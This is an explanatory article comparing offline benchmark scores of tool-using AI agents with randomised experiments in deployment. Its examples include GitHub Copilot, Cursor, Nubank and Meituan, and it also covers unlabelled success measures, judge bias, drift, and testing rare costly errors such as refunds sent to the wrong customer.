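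Here the offline benchmark stopped a bad version before users saw it. A score for tool names would probably have been less useful, because `grep` can be the right choice whether the agent is looking for one function or for half the project. With the better instructions, the agent made about as many calls as before, but more of them targeted relevant code. GitHub doesn't publish the size of the offline drop or recovery, so we can't tell from this case how many offline points correspond to a 20% saving.

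The success didn't carry over to another product. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports that a randomised experiment with similarly narrow instructions in Copilot CLI, the command-line version, showed higher costs. A developer at the command line may change direction several times and often has no single proposed change to start from, so broad exploration can be worth its cost. A team that relied on the code review result would have wrongly predicted lower costs in Copilot CLI, even though the tools were the same.

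### Other published comparisons

Few companies have published both offline and deployed results for the same change to a tool-using agent. No published study appears to compare tool-choice accuracy with differences in task success measured in randomised experiments over a series of changes. The available comparisons mostly use broader scores, and many come from companies describing their own successful products, so they probably overstate how well offline and deployed results agree.

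Offline testing succeeded in one Copilot CLI example and failed in another. In the first, the `view` tool had been numbering every line of the files it returned, although the agent no longer needed the numbers. Removing them cut model costs by about 5% in offline benchmarks, and cut daily model costs per user by about 3% in a randomised experiment in deployment. The offline test correctly predicted a saving but overestimated its size.

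In the other example, GitHub cut the instructions for starting helper agents by about half. The offline tests found no problems, but a randomised experiment showed that some agents that should have worked in parallel now ran one after another. The engineers had not thought to test for this offline. They stopped the experiment, wrote an offline test for that behaviour and replaced the faulty rule with one sentence.

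Gains measured offline can shrink far more in deployment when a change matters for only some requests. *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reports the results of giving Cursor's agent a semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning instead of exact text. On a test of questions about codebases, the tool raised accuracy by 12.5% on average. In a randomised comparison, it increased the amount of the agent's code that users kept by only 0.3%, or 2.6% in codebases with at least 1,000 files.

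Heule and colleagues explain that the comparison included every request, and many don't need a search. If a tool raises success by 12 points on the requests that need it, and those make up a tenth of traffic, overall success rises by only 1.2 points. The share of requests that needed the tool can't be calculated from Cursor's figures, which measure different things, but a team can estimate that share for its own product from its logs. Smaller rises also take more sessions to detect, and a 1.2-point rise needs nearly three times as many as a two-point rise.

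Nubank has published the longest series of comparisons for an agent that uses tools. Its card-delivery agent looks up where a customer's card is and can order a replacement. Gupta and colleagues compared ten deployed versions with the original, plotting the change in offline failure rate against the change in a customer satisfaction score. Two versions that cut offline failures by 20 to 25 points raised satisfaction by up to 37, while one with almost no offline improvement barely changed satisfaction.

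This is encouraging, but the ten versions aren't independent. They all share one baseline, and later versions added to earlier ones, so both measures could improve together as the team gave the agent abilities the original lacked, such as looking up a delivery or ordering a card. The team also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions before release, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked them.

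A later Nubank study, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), tested simulated conversations in which language models play the customer and produce the tools' replies. It compared four versions of the card-delivery agent in simulation and in production, using the same automated graders for both. Simulation and production scores had a correlation of 0.74. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two, and a random ordering of four versions would do at least that well one time in six. A simpler simulator, built from two language models without the same planning, ranked the best version worst. Offline and production failure rates differed by up to 12 points, so the simulation was more useful for ordering versions than for predicting their failure rates.

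The same team used simulations to screen a replacement for the model behind a newer card agent. The candidate, Qwen3.5, failed to complete 22.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 37.6% for the current model. However, it failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the current model, so the team improved the candidate's prompt before testing it on customers. In the randomised comparison, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. The simulation helped by finding a fault to fix, but the team could not have predicted the size of the gain from its mixed scores.

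*ATLAS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows one new version of an assistant at Meituan, a Chinese local-services company, through several stages of evaluation. In offline replays, the new version improved on every group of measures, most of all in the use of tools. The team expected better scores because they had trained the agent on some of those measures, so they also had people compare answers to 1,000 real requests without knowing which version was which. The share of relevant recommendations rose by 6.2 points. In a 14-day randomised comparison with nearly two million users per group, the new version then led to 6.1% more paid orders. The evidence for this version is strong at each stage, but a single change can't show how well the offline measures would predict the results of the next one.

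Outside tool use, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, compared results from five offline benchmarks with 20 randomised experiments on the code suggestions that Copilot shows while a developer types. No relationship remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number they had tested. One benchmark's score rose with both the number of suggestions that developers accepted and the number they dismissed, probably because it partly measured how often the model made a suggestion. The number of times a model offered no edit correlated weakly with the amount of code kept, positively in one phase of the project and negatively in the next.

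Gong and colleagues had at most ten experiments in each phase, too few to rule out a useful relationship. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports a more favourable result, a correlation of 0.74 between a language model's correctness scores for proposed recommendation strategies and the strategies' later results on users. Neither study involved choosing tools, so they mainly show how much the relationship between offline scores and deployment results can vary with the product and the test.

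Research papers on tool selection usually don't report results from deployment. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a search step that shortlists tools from a set of 121 MCP tools, and tested it on 140 requests. A shortlist of three contained at least one relevant tool for 97.1% of requests, but on average it contained only 59.6% of the relevant tools. Some of the figures also conflict. For a shortlist of one, precision should equal the share of requests with a relevant tool, but the paper gives 92.1% for precision and 85.0% for the share.

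Mudunuri and colleagues list the lack of online evaluation as a limitation and say that randomised tests in production would provide stronger evidence. Copilot's drop from 94.5% to 72% is a good reason not to expect 97.1% in a working product. *CogniLife* (2026), a study of a marketplace of AI agents, proposes four randomised tests that would connect its offline scores to users' behaviour, but nobody has run them yet.

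### When nobody recorded the right answer

Success in deployment often has no gold label. A user who stops replying may have got what they needed or may have given up. Companies therefore use indirect measures, such as survey answers, code that users keep, completed orders, or cases that never reach a human agent.

Each of these measures can improve while the service gets worse. Gupta and colleagues note that a support team can raise satisfaction with its agent by sending difficult cases to people, which lowers the share that the agent resolves. Looking at both measures shows when this happens. Surveys also cover few users. Nubank's comparison of its newer card agent with the old one used about 27,800 observations to measure cases finished without a person, but only about 2,000 to measure satisfaction. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, although random assignment at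 least gives both versions the same kind of survey.

Having people label a random sample of sessions is slower but more direct. With 400 labelled sessions and a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. That is precise enough to check whether an offline score of 90% is close to the deployed level, but far too imprecise to detect a two-point change. The labellers can also record which tool the model should have chosen, so the team can measure tool-choice accuracy on real traffic and add new entries to its test file.

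A language-model judge can label many more sessions, but it may be more accurate on one version than the other. In an example from Schultzberg, the judge labels 90% of the old version's good answers as good but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes in an unfamiliar style. The new version is two points better, but the judge's scores make it look 0.25 points worse. Labeling more sessions would make the result more precise without removing the bias. The team can find such a bias by having people check a sample of the judge's labels for both versions.

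### When users and servers change

A relationship between offline and deployed results can also go out of date. Users bring new kinds of requests, server operators rename tools, and a new model may no longer make the mistakes a test was designed to catch. The figures of 94.5% and 72%, for example, describe an earlier design of Copilot in VS Code. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that the model now loads full tool definitions only when it needs them.

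A team that releases changes on offline evidence alone stops measuring their deployed effects, so it may not notice when its offline score becomes less predictive of them. A broken relationship also does the most damage in these cases. Schultzberg recommends still running randomised comparisons on a random share of these changes. If a team makes 50 description edits a year and randomly picks one in five to test, it adds ten entries a year to its record of past changes. That is enough to notice if offline gains stop producing any benefit, but not if the relationship weakens slightly.

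The test file needs fresh requests as well. For its automated graders, *ATLAS* keeps about 1,000 reference examples per measure from the last six months of logs, and replaces old ones as new failures appear. Each replacement changes what the score means, so a team that wants to compare this year's gains with last year's also has to keep a fixed set of old requests.

### Errors too harmful to test on users

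Randomised comparisons are a poor way to study rare and serious mistakes. Suppose an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer once in 10,000 sessions, and a team wants to know whether a new version does so twice as often. By the same formula as before, the team would need about 235,000 sessions per group. If the new version is that much worse, it would send about 47 refunds to the wrong customer during the test, compared with about 24 for the old version.

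For such errors, a sealed copy of the software is a better place to start, because the team can write many tasks likely to trigger the mistake, while in real traffic these situations might come up once a month. The sealed test can show which version makes the mistake more often in a given situation, but the team has to estimate from its logs how often that situation occurs.

The team can also run the agent on real requests and have an employee approve or reject each refund call it writes before the call runs. The share of rejected calls is a deployed error rate that the team can compare with its offline one. Employees who approve hundreds of correct calls a day may start to miss the wrong ones, so a second person should recheck a random sample of approvals.
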